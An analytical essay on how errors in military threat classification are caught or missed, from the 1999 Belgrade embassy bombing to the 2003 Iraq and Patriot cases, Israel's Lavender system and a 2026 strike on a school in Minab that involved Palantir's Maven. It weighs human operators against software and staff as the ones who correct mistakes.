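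After the strike, officials knew of the mistake within hours, and Cohen and Tenet (1999) admitted it the next day in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*. A week after the bombing, Tenet told his staff in a message, later released by the CIA (1999), that the Pentagon's extensive process for checking targets had failed to catch the CIA's error.

Some of the repairs applied to more than the single case. The agencies responsible for intelligence and mapping set up procedures for updating critical databases quickly. Government departments were to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or a new one opened. Hamre suggested that target files describe how an analyst found the location, with higher standards for city office buildings than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise.

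The reporting rule covered embassies but not other protected buildings. Tenet had named a broader cause, saying that analysts built the databases to catalogue targets rather than things that are not targets, and that managers often cut maintenance first when resources ran short. In his annual report, carried in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000), he called the bombing "a painful wake-up call" about keeping databases current.

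Hamre testified that this was the only such misidentification among 900 targets. He also listed 30 instances of unintended damage in the campaign, and investigators had not yet established whether human error or mechanical failure caused 14 of them. One in 900 is therefore the lowest estimate of the misidentification rate. If the bomb had hit an ordinary office block instead of an embassy whose government protested at once, the file might still describe the building as a procurement headquarters.

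### Fifty attempts to kill Iraq's leaders

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States made fifty air strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. Human Rights Watch published that count in December 2003, after a month of fieldwork. Its researchers studied four of the strikes and found that they had killed 42 civilians. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, had recommended the fifty strikes.

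The label here was a claim that a particular man was at particular coordinates. Much of the evidence came from intercepted Thuraya satellite phones, whose built-in GPS was accurate only to within 100 metres. The caller could be anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres, which in a city would be mostly other people's homes. The method also tracked a phone rather than a person, and Iraqi leaders probably guessed that the Americans were listening. Planners looked for confirmation from informants, but their reports also proved wrong, including the tip that led to the opening strike of the war, aimed at Saddam Hussein.

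Neighbors could contradict the label, and they repeatedly told Human Rights Watch that the leaders had not been there. Nobody on the attacking side was in a position to ask them during the fighting. The military's own damage assessments could not keep up with the battlefield, and a senior official at US Central Command called the process "broken" for that reason.

Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a more favourable account at the time. He said the military investigated every possible case of unintended civilian harm and corrected errors as it went, and that investigators looked at whether the bombs had hit their aim points. But a bomb can hit its aim point even if no leader was ever there. An investigator who checked only accuracy would record that strike as a success, and the military would keep using the method that chose the coordinates.

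Counting results would have revealed the problem early. If planners had expected one strike in four to kill its target, the chance of eleven failures in a row would have been about 4%, which is reason enough to suspend the method with 39 strikes still to come. The count would not need to distinguish a leader who had left an hour earlier from one who had never been there, because in both cases the intelligence was not good enough to act on. But someone has to be assigned to keep the count. An Air Force report of August 2003 on time-sensitive targeting in Afghanistan found no mechanism for measuring how well that process performed. Human Rights Watch thought the criticism applied equally to Iraq.

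Garlasco eventually compared his own labels with what was on the ground. According to Baker's essay, he left the Pentagon for Human Rights Watch about two weeks after the invasion, travelled to Iraq and stood in the crater of a strike he had targeted. By then he had no power over the target list. Human Rights Watch's report recommended abandoning leadership strikes of this kind until the military had fixed its intelligence and targeting, but the report came months after the last of the fifty strikes.

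The same report contains evidence that the American military can correct itself. It found that planned attacks on fixed targets had mostly done little harm to civilians. Staff had estimated the likely harm from these attacks months in advance, and a Central Command official said they had thrown out many of more than 11,000 aim points. In Yugoslavia in 1999, US aircraft had bombed many civilian convoys after mistaking them for military ones. In Iraq, the researchers learned of only one civilian vehicle that an aircraft had attacked by mistake. Human Rights Watch credits lessons from earlier wars for the improvement. Ground troops in Iraq, who could see vehicles up close, may also have helped. Either way, the improvement came between wars four years apart, whereas planners used the failed method of targeting leaders until the end of the war in Iraq.

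### Did the British shifts do better because they were slower?

People find it harder to question a target once a force has put work into it. Lindsay saw this when he studied special operations targeting in Iraq. As Baker summarises his findings, analysts put what they knew about a person on a presentation slide, the target intelligence package, and few people then examined the information behind it. The file grew as the hunt went on. Staff had many ways to add to it but few ways to check how it had been put together, and they became reluctant to ask whether some of the people they were hunting were potential allies.

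Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied time-sensitive targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in work that Baker also draws on. Royal Air Force officers held senior posts in the American-led air operations centre and ran some of its shifts. American leaders pressed ahead, while the British officers reconsidered risks and benefits before they approved a strike. Fyfe reported no friendly fire and no significant collateral damage on the British-led shifts, and wrote that on numerous occasions the British officer in charge kept the operation from moving too fast. Baker reads this as proof that the deliberation later reformers treated as delay had caught mistakes.

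Fyfe gave other explanations besides delay. The British worked under tighter rules of engagement, so they could approve fewer kinds of strike, and a shift that rejects more of the risky attacks will cause less harm however quickly it decides. He also credited the officers' "more reserved, conservative personalities", which other British officers might not share and a procedure would be even less likely to reproduce.

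The British also had unusual authority to refuse operations. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) records that Britain approved every targeting operation that used British aircraft or bases and influenced specific American target plans on several occasions. The ministry had delegated power to its commanders in the region to allow rapid attacks on time-sensitive targets, so the British system was not slow by design.

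*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), a US military press article, describes a check that American crews also had, the collateral damage estimates that the time-sensitive targeting team made before each strike. But a Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all the leadership strikes, because it believed it had no time. If the source is right, slower shifts may have done better partly because they completed a check that the rules already required.

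Chance could also account for some of the difference. If British officers ran a third of the shifts and the centre's strikes caused three friendly-fire incidents, there would be about a 30% chance that none happened on a British shift. Separating the explanations would require comparing shifts with the same rules, similar targets and a known number of strikes. Fyfe's outcomes are also weak evidence of whether threat labels were right. None of the fifty leadership strikes killed its intended target, so any that a British-led shift approved also failed.

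The comparison still supports a narrower claim, that the two officers differed in their authority to stop a strike. The officer on a British-led shift could refuse one, and by Fyfe's account did so often enough for colleagues to notice. The officer who telephoned Naples in 1999 had no such power, although he had better evidence than most duty officers ever get.

### Every source agreed in Khost

A person with the authority to refuse to fire still needs a reason to, and sometimes all the evidence supports the wrong classification. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in August 2009 in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. His platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for about twenty hours. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team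 confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos did not have the problems that the staff in Belgrade or Baghdad had. He was on the spot, he knew and trusted the people who gave him information, and he alone decided. His three sources were also physically separate, unlike the copied coordinates in the embassy file, but they may still have been less independent than they looked. The intercepts led everyone to expect an approaching enemy, and people who expect an enemy are more likely to see a distant moving figure as one. Rangers and insurgents on the same ridge would also move in much the same way.

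He learned of the mistake almost at once through a panicked radio call, because the people under fire were on his side and had radios. The call corrected only that engagement. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also bound to find out before long, since an air force notices when its aircraft fail to return. An Afghan family hit in the same way would have had nobody to call.

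Ramos thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision. Such software could have helped if it had data the platoon lacked, such as the live positions of the other Rangers. With only the same three reports, it would have found no contradiction to flag.

### When correction worked

| Case | Wrong label | Who held contrary evidence | Time until correction | What changed |
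|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos, 1968–72 | Noise as trucks, explosions as destroyed trucks | CIA, reconnaissance crews | More than three years | One season's count, by under 8% |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Embassy as procurement headquarters | Officials who had visited, one doubting officer | Hours after the strike | Database procedures, mainly for embassies |
| Iraq, 2003, leadership strikes | Phone coordinates as a leader's location | Neighbours | Months | Nothing during the invasion |
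| Iraq, 2003, British-led shifts | Not specified | Officer in charge | Before launch | Individual strikes |
| Khost, 2009 | Rangers' location as the enemy's | The Rangers under fire | Moments | One engagement |

Correction was fast when someone who had not taken the classification from others could speak directly to someone able to stop the attack. The Rangers under fire could reach their platoon leader by radio, and a British shift leader could refuse on his own authority. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had independent knowledge and three days, but he reached only working-level staff, who misunderstood the question he was raising. Time helped people who had both knowledge and access to someone who could act on it. The CIA had years to dispute the truck counts, but the Air Force kept counting explosions.

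Changing a category required a person or office that compared results across many strikes and had the power to alter the method. Nobody did this during the leadership strikes. In the other cases, it took an event too large for the force to explain away, either an invasion by trucks that the sensors had missed or a diplomatic crisis with China. Civilian deaths from a strike seldom cause such an event.

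These cases are a poor guide to how often people catch mistakes, because most of them became famous when something went wrong. A target that an analyst removes from a list leaves little trace, so there may have been many more occasions than the numerous ones Fyfe mentions. The cases do allow a comparison between positions in the process. Hamre testified that the bomber crew over Belgrade did exactly what its orders required. The crew had satellite-guided bombs and a set of coordinates, and the building had no flag or seal visible from above, so having people in the cockpit provided no way to notice the mistake. Officials who had been inside the embassy could have corrected the file if anyone had asked them.

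## Where does error correction go when the operator is removed?

A machine would have hit the same building in Belgrade, so a force that replaced that crew with software would have lost no check. The argument against removing operators is stronger when it covers more people than the crew, because automation can also take over the work of the analysts, planners and duty officers who handle a label before the attack, as the Pentagon's Maven targeting software does. In that form the argument has five steps:

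1. Threat categories keep going wrong, because the people, objects and habits they describe keep changing.
2. People who work on targets notice some of these failures even though no procedure tells them to look.
3. Categories go wrong just as often after those people leave, so somebody still has to correct them.
4. The task passes to those who label training data, set thresholds, test software, maintain databases and retrain models.
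5. These people work at a different time and place from the attack and carry less responsibility for it, so they will miss errors that an operator would have caught, or correct them later.

The trade school and the phones that changed hands illustrate how categories go wrong. It is less clear that people notice failures nobody asked them to look for, or that the automated systems replacing them would do worse.

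### Judgement that no checklist asks for

Baker's Artificial Bureaucracy essay suggests why organisations so easily lose the people whose judgement they depend on. An organisation that runs on formal procedure draws its authority from appearing to follow rules. If it admitted that results depended on staff discretion, the procedure would look optional, and critics could call its decisions political. So staff use judgement and present it as following the procedure. Baker calls this the bureaucratic double bind.

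Suppose a target board meets every Tuesday to review coordinates, choice of weapon and expected harm to the surroundings. An analyst who once served in the province looks at the next file and asks whether the building listed as a workshop is now a school, though the agenda doesn't include that check. If the army replaces the meeting with software that sends each file from one approval to the next, the analyst loses the chance to ask, and an auditor wouldn't notice because every item on the agenda still gets checked.

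Baker's example of a reformer who makes this mistake is Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, the company behind Maven. In a 2025 book, Karp admires bee swarms, in which scouts pass on their findings without weekly reports or meetings. Baker thinks the meetings gave people a chance to notice that a category no longer fitted the case, and that Karp has built a bureaucracy that "runs exactly as written". Baker also cites the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that organisations adopt numerical rules because they are easier to defend than judgement, whether or not they are more accurate.

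The thesis explains a good deal but is hard to test. If staff hide their corrections inside routine work, nobody has a count of them, and there could be many or almost none. Baker's own cases are mixed, since three meetings on the Belgrade file caught nothing. Hidden discretion can also make a category worse, as it did when the commander in Gaza interpreted a rule by telling his soldiers that anyone who crossed a line was a terrorist. To gather evidence, a force could record why its staff drop proposed targets and see how often the reason is not on any checklist.

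### Which corrections move, and to whom

*Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons to keep a person involved in an algorithm's individual decisions. Several have nothing to do with accuracy, such as having someone to hold liable or slowing the process down. The corrective reasons come in three forms. Error correction fixes answers that are factually wrong. Situational correction fixes answers that are right in general but wrong in the particular case, as when medical software assumes that blood transfusions are an option but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Bias correction fixes answers that may fit the data but reproduce a prejudice that society rejects.

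An operator corrects an error by seeing that a building labeled a workshop is a school. An operator who holds fire on soldiers trying to surrender makes a situational correction, because the label "enemy soldier" is accurate. An analyst corrects a bias by objecting that a rule marks almost every young man in a district as a threat.

The best numbers that Crootof and colleagues give for the value of human reviewers come from Michigan's unemployment agency, which used software called MIDAS to detect fraud. For a time, the software accused people and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Reviewers seem to have removed many errors but left many others, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The correction came from outside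 the agency, when some of the people it had accused brought a class action and the state agreed to put a person into every fraud decision. People killed by mistake can't sue, and their relatives may never learn what threat category they were given.

The table sets out where each correction would have to happen without the operator.

| What an operator could notice | Who would have to correct it instead | What would prompt them |
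|---|---|---|
| The object is not what the file records, such as a workshop with teenagers at the door | Staff who maintain the facilities database | A report of the move, a scheduled review, or a comparison with newer maps |
| The label is right but should not apply now, such as soldiers who are surrendering | Designers who write the target profile | A test scenario that includes surrender, or an inquiry afterwards |
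| The sensor reading looks wrong, such as a "missile" that flies like an aircraft | Software engineers and testers | A failed test, a logged malfunction, or an accident |
| The enemy has changed its habits | Analysts who write the criteria, engineers who retrain the model | A change in the number of things flagged, or in the share that checks confirm |
| The rule marks mostly harmless people of one kind | Those who choose and label the training examples | A count of errors for each group, or complaints from outside |
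| Too many of the flagged people are harmless | The commander who sets the threshold | A sample check |

Seeing the target can prompt an operator to question it. The operator needs a view, which the Belgrade crew lacked, but nobody has to plan for the moment when something looks odd. Every prompt in the right-hand column works only if somebody has arranged it in advance, by requiring reports, paying for sample checks or writing the right test. Otherwise the error remains and nobody is alerted to it.

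Removing the operator harms some kinds of error correction more than others. Operators were never well placed to correct a threshold, because a flagged person looks the same whatever the base rate is. A staff with a few dozen checked outcomes can do it better. Staff can also correct records better, as long as someone reports the change. Corrections that depend on the situation are the hardest to transfer from the operator. A designer can design a weapon to recognise raised hands, but would have to foresee all the other ways frightened people try to surrender.

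The people in the middle column also have less contact with those who know what goes wrong in use. In *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, Ding describes the experience of Matt Jaffe, who had served on US warships in the Vietnam War and in the 1970s worked for RCA, the contractor for the Navy's Aegis air-defence system. Jaffe fought with his boss for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but crews did not get one. He recalls that the Navy sent people to one meeting of a few hours to review the software requirements. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them when Aegis data showed it climbing. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

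The missing display may not have been decisive. Aegis had possibly reassigned the airliner's track number to another aircraft, which was actually descending, without alerting the crew. In this case, the people at the scene introduced the error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the shootdown as an example of a crew rejecting a correct answer from a machine, though Ding credits Aegis only with accurate flight data, not with identifying the aircraft as civilian.

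There is fairly strong evidence that people who design a system badly have faced fewer consequences than people who use it badly. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Ten sailors died when the destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but Crootof and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the ship's confusing navigation system.

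An army could change that, for instance by making a named official answerable for the age of each record. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely settled once a military has a system in service, so the Pentagon should require independent certification before it awards a contract. Certification would probably have caught the missing Aegis display, but it would do less about a category that was accurate when tested and went wrong two years later. Distance from the fighting also has advantages, because a database manager who is not under fire can compare several hundred records before deciding which kind to distrust.

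### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries had people at the controls when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq. The two cases show what happens to error correction when operators are still present but mostly stop correcting errors. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later investigated the shootdowns, gives an insider's account in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

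Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. That logic worked there, where few friendly objects fly. With Patriot, the Army applied it to lower and far more crowded airspace, where friendly objects are more common and a system is more likely to mistake one object for another.

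Hawley calls Patriot's manual mode semi-automatic and its auto-fire mode automatic. The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the automation as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but a person who can only override is on the loop rather than in it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became very confident in it despite anecdotes about near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the known hazards of such automation. In the following years, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

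On 23 March 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which the rules allowed a battery to attack in self-defence. The battery fired, and both airmen died. Hawley does not state which mode the battery was in. A British inquiry, which Ding quotes, found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, so somebody may well have chosen to fire, with very little to base the decision on. Testers had already learned that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in crew training.

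Commanders in the field made the first correction without new software. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. About ten days after the first shootdown, interference between radars produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", wanting the batteries to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. When a launcher was made ready, it fired. As the interceptor approached the false target, its seeker found the F/A-18, and the pilot died. The standby order had been a reasonable correction, but it gave "ready" a second meaning that the system's designers had not planned for.

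*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the general who commissioned the investigation complained of the crews' "absolute trust in automation". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and taught little high-level judgement. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. On that reading, responsibility for catching errors had passed from the crews to the engineers and testers well before 2003, although no operator had been removed, and the engineers and testers had left a known fault in place.

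Most of the changes made afterwards put people back into the decision. The Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more in that campaign. The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement and so replaces the standby trick (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Instructors began to teach incidents like those of 2003 and how to question the system's classifications.

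Training and staffing hardly changed. Courses did not become much longer, and the personnel system still moved people on before they were proficient. A new training method did well in a demonstration with an operational unit, but the Army bought the extra equipment without adopting the method. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades when events departed from the script.

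Hawley has a stake in this account because he predicted the trouble and worked on the remedies. But the Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, and Ding, who drew partly on interviews with people who had built and tested such systems, puts even more of the blame on the way the Army buys software. Hawley does not oppose automation. He thinks people have too little time to respond to a salvo of ballistic missiles, and that a crew that distrusts the system too much would also fail.

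### Lavender and the Gospel

Lost aircraft prompted the changes to Patriot. The Israeli army had no such prompt in Gaza, where Lavender marked people and a second system, Habsora (the Gospel), marked buildings. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* summarises reports that the Gospel works "almost automatically". A Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, found that the army used the Gospel to refill its stock of targets quickly so that bombing could continue without interruption.

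Lavender's mistakes could have come to light when staff ran the sample check that produced the 90% figure, when commanders decided how much evidence was enough to mark someone, or when officers approved individual names. Most of the controversy concerns the approval stage. An officer told +972 Magazine that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each name, enough to make sure that the person was male, and that people often served as a "rubber stamp" (quoted in Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024). Common Dreams quotes another source, B., who put the time at "just a few seconds" and recalled that officers had done other checks at first.

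Checking that a target is male catches cases where a man has passed his phone to his wife or daughter, but it would not catch the reported handovers to a son or an older brother. The short review also follows from the number of names. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The longer review would occupy twenty officers on eight-hour shifts for well over a month. An army that wanted to strike thousands of people in the first weeks of a war could not have given each name a careful look without many more reviewers.

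The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It later told the Washington Post that such tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Independent researchers Kahn and colleagues also have doubts, writing in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and citing the Washington Post investigation. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

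That brief footnote also places the Israeli controversies outside the paper's scope. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine were anonymous and described the opening weeks of the war, so practice may have differed between units or changed later. The review time remains unsettled, but the dispute is mostly about the last stage. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision was how much confidence to require, and it came before any officer saw a name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, also calls the threshold arguably the point where human involvement matters most. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine after its first report also attributed the destruction to human decisions.

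Suppose Lavender marked 37,000 people at one threshold, and 33,300 of them really were militants, matching the sample's 90%. Commanders then lower the threshold, and the system marks another 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 are militants. Precision over the whole list falls to 79%, and the number of people marked wrongly rises from 3,700 to 9,700. The officers who approve names see the same screen and still believe that nine marks in ten are right. The original sample can't reveal the drop because it contained none of the added names. Checking twenty of those names would reveal it, since about twelve would be wrong instead of the usual two. Someone would have to require a new sample after every change of threshold, and the reporting describes no such rule.

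Ynet's summary of the Washington Post investigation reports concern that the AI-driven approach of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had weakened human intelligence. If that is right, the army was losing some of its ability to notice when the software was wrong while relying on it more.

### Correct it once, and it is correct everywhere

Corrections that only operators know spread poorly and are easily lost. The platoon leader in Khost learned something about one ridge on one day. The officer who remembered where the Belgrade agency had its headquarters left for a training course and took that knowledge with him. Patriot crews turned over so fast that each new one had to learn the system's faults again, if it learned them at all. An engineer who corrects a rule in shared software corrects it for every battery, including those that have never met the problem, and next year's crews inherit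 the correction without any training. This is the best reason to welcome moving error correction away from the operator, and it applies even when the software is simple.

Whether crews or software would make fewer mistakes depends partly on how often mistakes are reported and how quickly engineers fix the software, both of which a force could measure. In a force of 100 batteries, each might meet a certain confusing radar pattern about once in 100 days, so the force would meet it about once a day. If every crew gets it wrong the first time, learns from the mistake and tells nobody else, the crews will make 100 mistakes in total. Software repeats the mistake until someone changes it. If one mistake in twenty leads to a report that reaches the engineers, the force will make twenty on average before the first report arrives, then one more for each day the engineers need.

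If the repair takes 12 hours, the software makes about 21 mistakes in total, far fewer than the crews. If it takes 80 days, the totals are equal, and if it takes a year, the software makes 385. But if the army replaces every crew annually, the crews make nearly 100 mistakes each year, or almost 490 over five years, so the software makes fewer even with a year's delay. If the software is never repaired, it makes more mistakes than the crews.

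Software faults are sometimes repaired within hours and sometimes never properly repaired. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with planning software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The software began to fail under the load, and engineers made several repairs within 12 hours. By contrast, the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the Patriot system's trouble identifying friendly aircraft, which had shown up in training exercises, never received a robust fix. Ding attributes this to Raytheon and the Army locking the requirements at the start and leaving most testing to the end, when design changes had become too expensive. Until a fault in shared software is repaired, it affects every system that runs the software.

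Kessel Run's engineers had two advantages that a targeting staff may lack. They had liaison officers with the tool's users, and those users could see at once that it was not loading. When a threat label is wrong, the software still runs normally and the weapon still hits its coordinates, so the only sign of trouble is on the ground. Removing operators can therefore weaken the correction process that the objection relies on, because operators file some of the reports that engineers use to decide what to repair. Software that compared its records with newer maps or images might partly replace those reports.

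An order can also reach every unit at once, as a software update does. In 2003 the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, and it did so faster than any engineer could have rewritten the classification rules. Orders and software updates can spread a mistaken correction just as widely. If engineers respond to the Tornado shootdown by making Patriot slower to classify anything as an anti-radiation missile, every battery becomes easier to hit with a real one.

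How far a correction reaches depends on what someone has corrected. Changing one building's code from workshop to school corrects the record for every analyst and weapon that relies on the database, but it doesn't correct the records of other former workshops unless someone also orders a review of similar records.

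## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. American targeting files still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and nobody corrected them in time.

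Much of the public account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described its findings anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. They may also have reasons to stress some causes over others, for instance if they had opposed the staff cuts they describe.

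The death toll varies between sources. The latest count, from the Spanish news agency EFE on 27 November in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), is 156 dead: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same total. According to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, the mission took it from Minab's prosecutor, so the two counts probably share a source. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a higher early figure of at least 175. Human Rights Watch reported that figure and matched some names of the dead to body bags and coffins.

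### Nine years with the wrong label

The change of use was visible in commercial satellite images, which show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays the New York Times, dates the barrier and the separate entrance to 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, and ground markings for games and for lining up at assembly.

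If the pitch and the painted walls were still there, an analyst who followed the Joint Chiefs' rule on recent imagery would have had images showing them. Yet The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, lists outdated imagery among the causes that Pentagon investigators found. Perhaps staff used images older than the rule allows, or had recent ones and used them only to look for civilians around the target, which was the school itself.

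Some American analysts noticed changes at the site, one of them as early as 2019. That analyst logged remarks about the changes in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target in 1999 had three days to act and relied on memory and a telephone. The Minab remarks were written down more than six years before the strike and still didn't reach the people who chose the target. The wording of the remarks is not public, which makes the failure harder to judge. A mention of children in the yard would have been a stronger warning than a mention of a new wall, and a database manager who read only about the wall might have wanted more evidence before changing the site's code.

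In early 2026, Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had provided, according to people who told the New York Times about the preliminary findings. The agency supervises the facilities records. The command could assume that the agency kept them current, and the agency had no particular reason to reopen the file on one site in Minab.

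An early version of a Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, complicates this account. In it, the UN mission finds that the United States relied on unverified intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. A later version, published in The Business Times as *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, omits the commander and refers to the failure to update targeting databases. If there was such intelligence, a second, more recent error contributed to the strike, of the kind that caused the fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 to fail. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg emphasized the old classification, which is the better-supported explanation so far.

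### What Maven did with the label

Central Command prepared its targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon has made a cornerstone of its operations over the past year. Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Officials place it between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. In outline, the work goes as follows:

1. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture for commanders.
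2. Potential targets enter the system with the classification they already have. The Minab site entered as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
3. Staff use Maven to compare the proposals with the aims of the operation and to draw up a recommended list. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list of priorities, and the Minab site came out as a recommended target for the first day.
4. The proposals move on to people who review and approve them, traditionally including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and then to the launch crews. Users can coordinate much of this in Maven as well.

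The third step can make a wrong label more dangerous, because matching a target to an operation's aims does not test whether its label is correct. A site listed as belonging to the Guard fits an operation against the Guard's navy, so the better the software matches targets to aims, the more reliably it will recommend a school with that label.

That step used to take staff hours, but people involved in the inquiry said Maven condensed much of it into several minutes before the attack on Iran. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. An earlier stated aim, discussed in Baker's essay on the strike, was 1,000 decisions an hour, which would give twenty people working in parallel 72 seconds for each decision.

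The 72 seconds is the time a person would have to decide, whereas the 86 seconds is the interval between attacks that planners had prepared beforehand. Even if 20 people had only those same 24 hours to review the 1,000 targets, they would have had almost half an hour for each. The officials say the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. This is plausible, but nobody has published how long anyone spent on Minab.

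Checking the labels need not have taken long. If an analyst takes ten minutes to look at a recent image of a site and identify what it is now, 1,000 sites take about 167 hours, or little more than one eight-hour shift for twenty analysts. Ten minutes would be too short to identify some military sites, but it would probably be enough to recognize a school with a football pitch and assembly lines. If the planners knew their likely targets even a week ahead, they had time for this check, though someone would have needed to assign the work.

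One school among 1,000 targets also does not show that Maven's users made mistakes more often than earlier staffs. At the rate Hamre gave for Yugoslavia, one misidentified target in 900, a list of 1,000 targets would have about a 67% chance of containing at least one such mistake. Both rates are lower bounds, and the forces may have counted targets differently. The campaigns differ more clearly in speed. The embassy bombing came more than six weeks into the Yugoslav campaign, and NATO could change its procedures before attacking the remaining targets. In Iran, the force hit 1,000 targets in a day and had little chance to learn from the first mistake before it reached the last target.

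### Who was supposed to notice?

Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts similarly told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

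On the officials' account, people treated the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or a system had checked. Most experiments define automation bias a little differently, as following a machine's wrong advice. The absence of a warning is informative only if the system looks for the problem. Suppose one record in 100 is out of date. If software catches nine in ten of those and raises no false alarms, a record without a warning has about a one in 1,000 chance of being out of date. If the software never looks, the chance is still one in 100. A planner who wrongly believes the software is checking will think each record is about ten times less likely to be out of date than it is, and will see nothing on the screen to correct the mistake.

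Another possible check, the staff whose job was to prevent and investigate harm to civilians, had nearly disappeared. The Biden administration built up this staff after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, hiring about 166 people according to Crootof (2026), *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to Bloomberg. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

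No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations, so even a full team might not have seen the file. The review was never mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years. It includes mapping the civilian surroundings and assessing whether non-combatants are present, which start from the people on the ground rather than the target's code. That gives some reason to think a reviewer would have found a school with 403 pupils. But ten people facing 1,000 targets would each have had a hundred to study, and the officials were unsure that a review would have raised questions.

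### The inspector general's review

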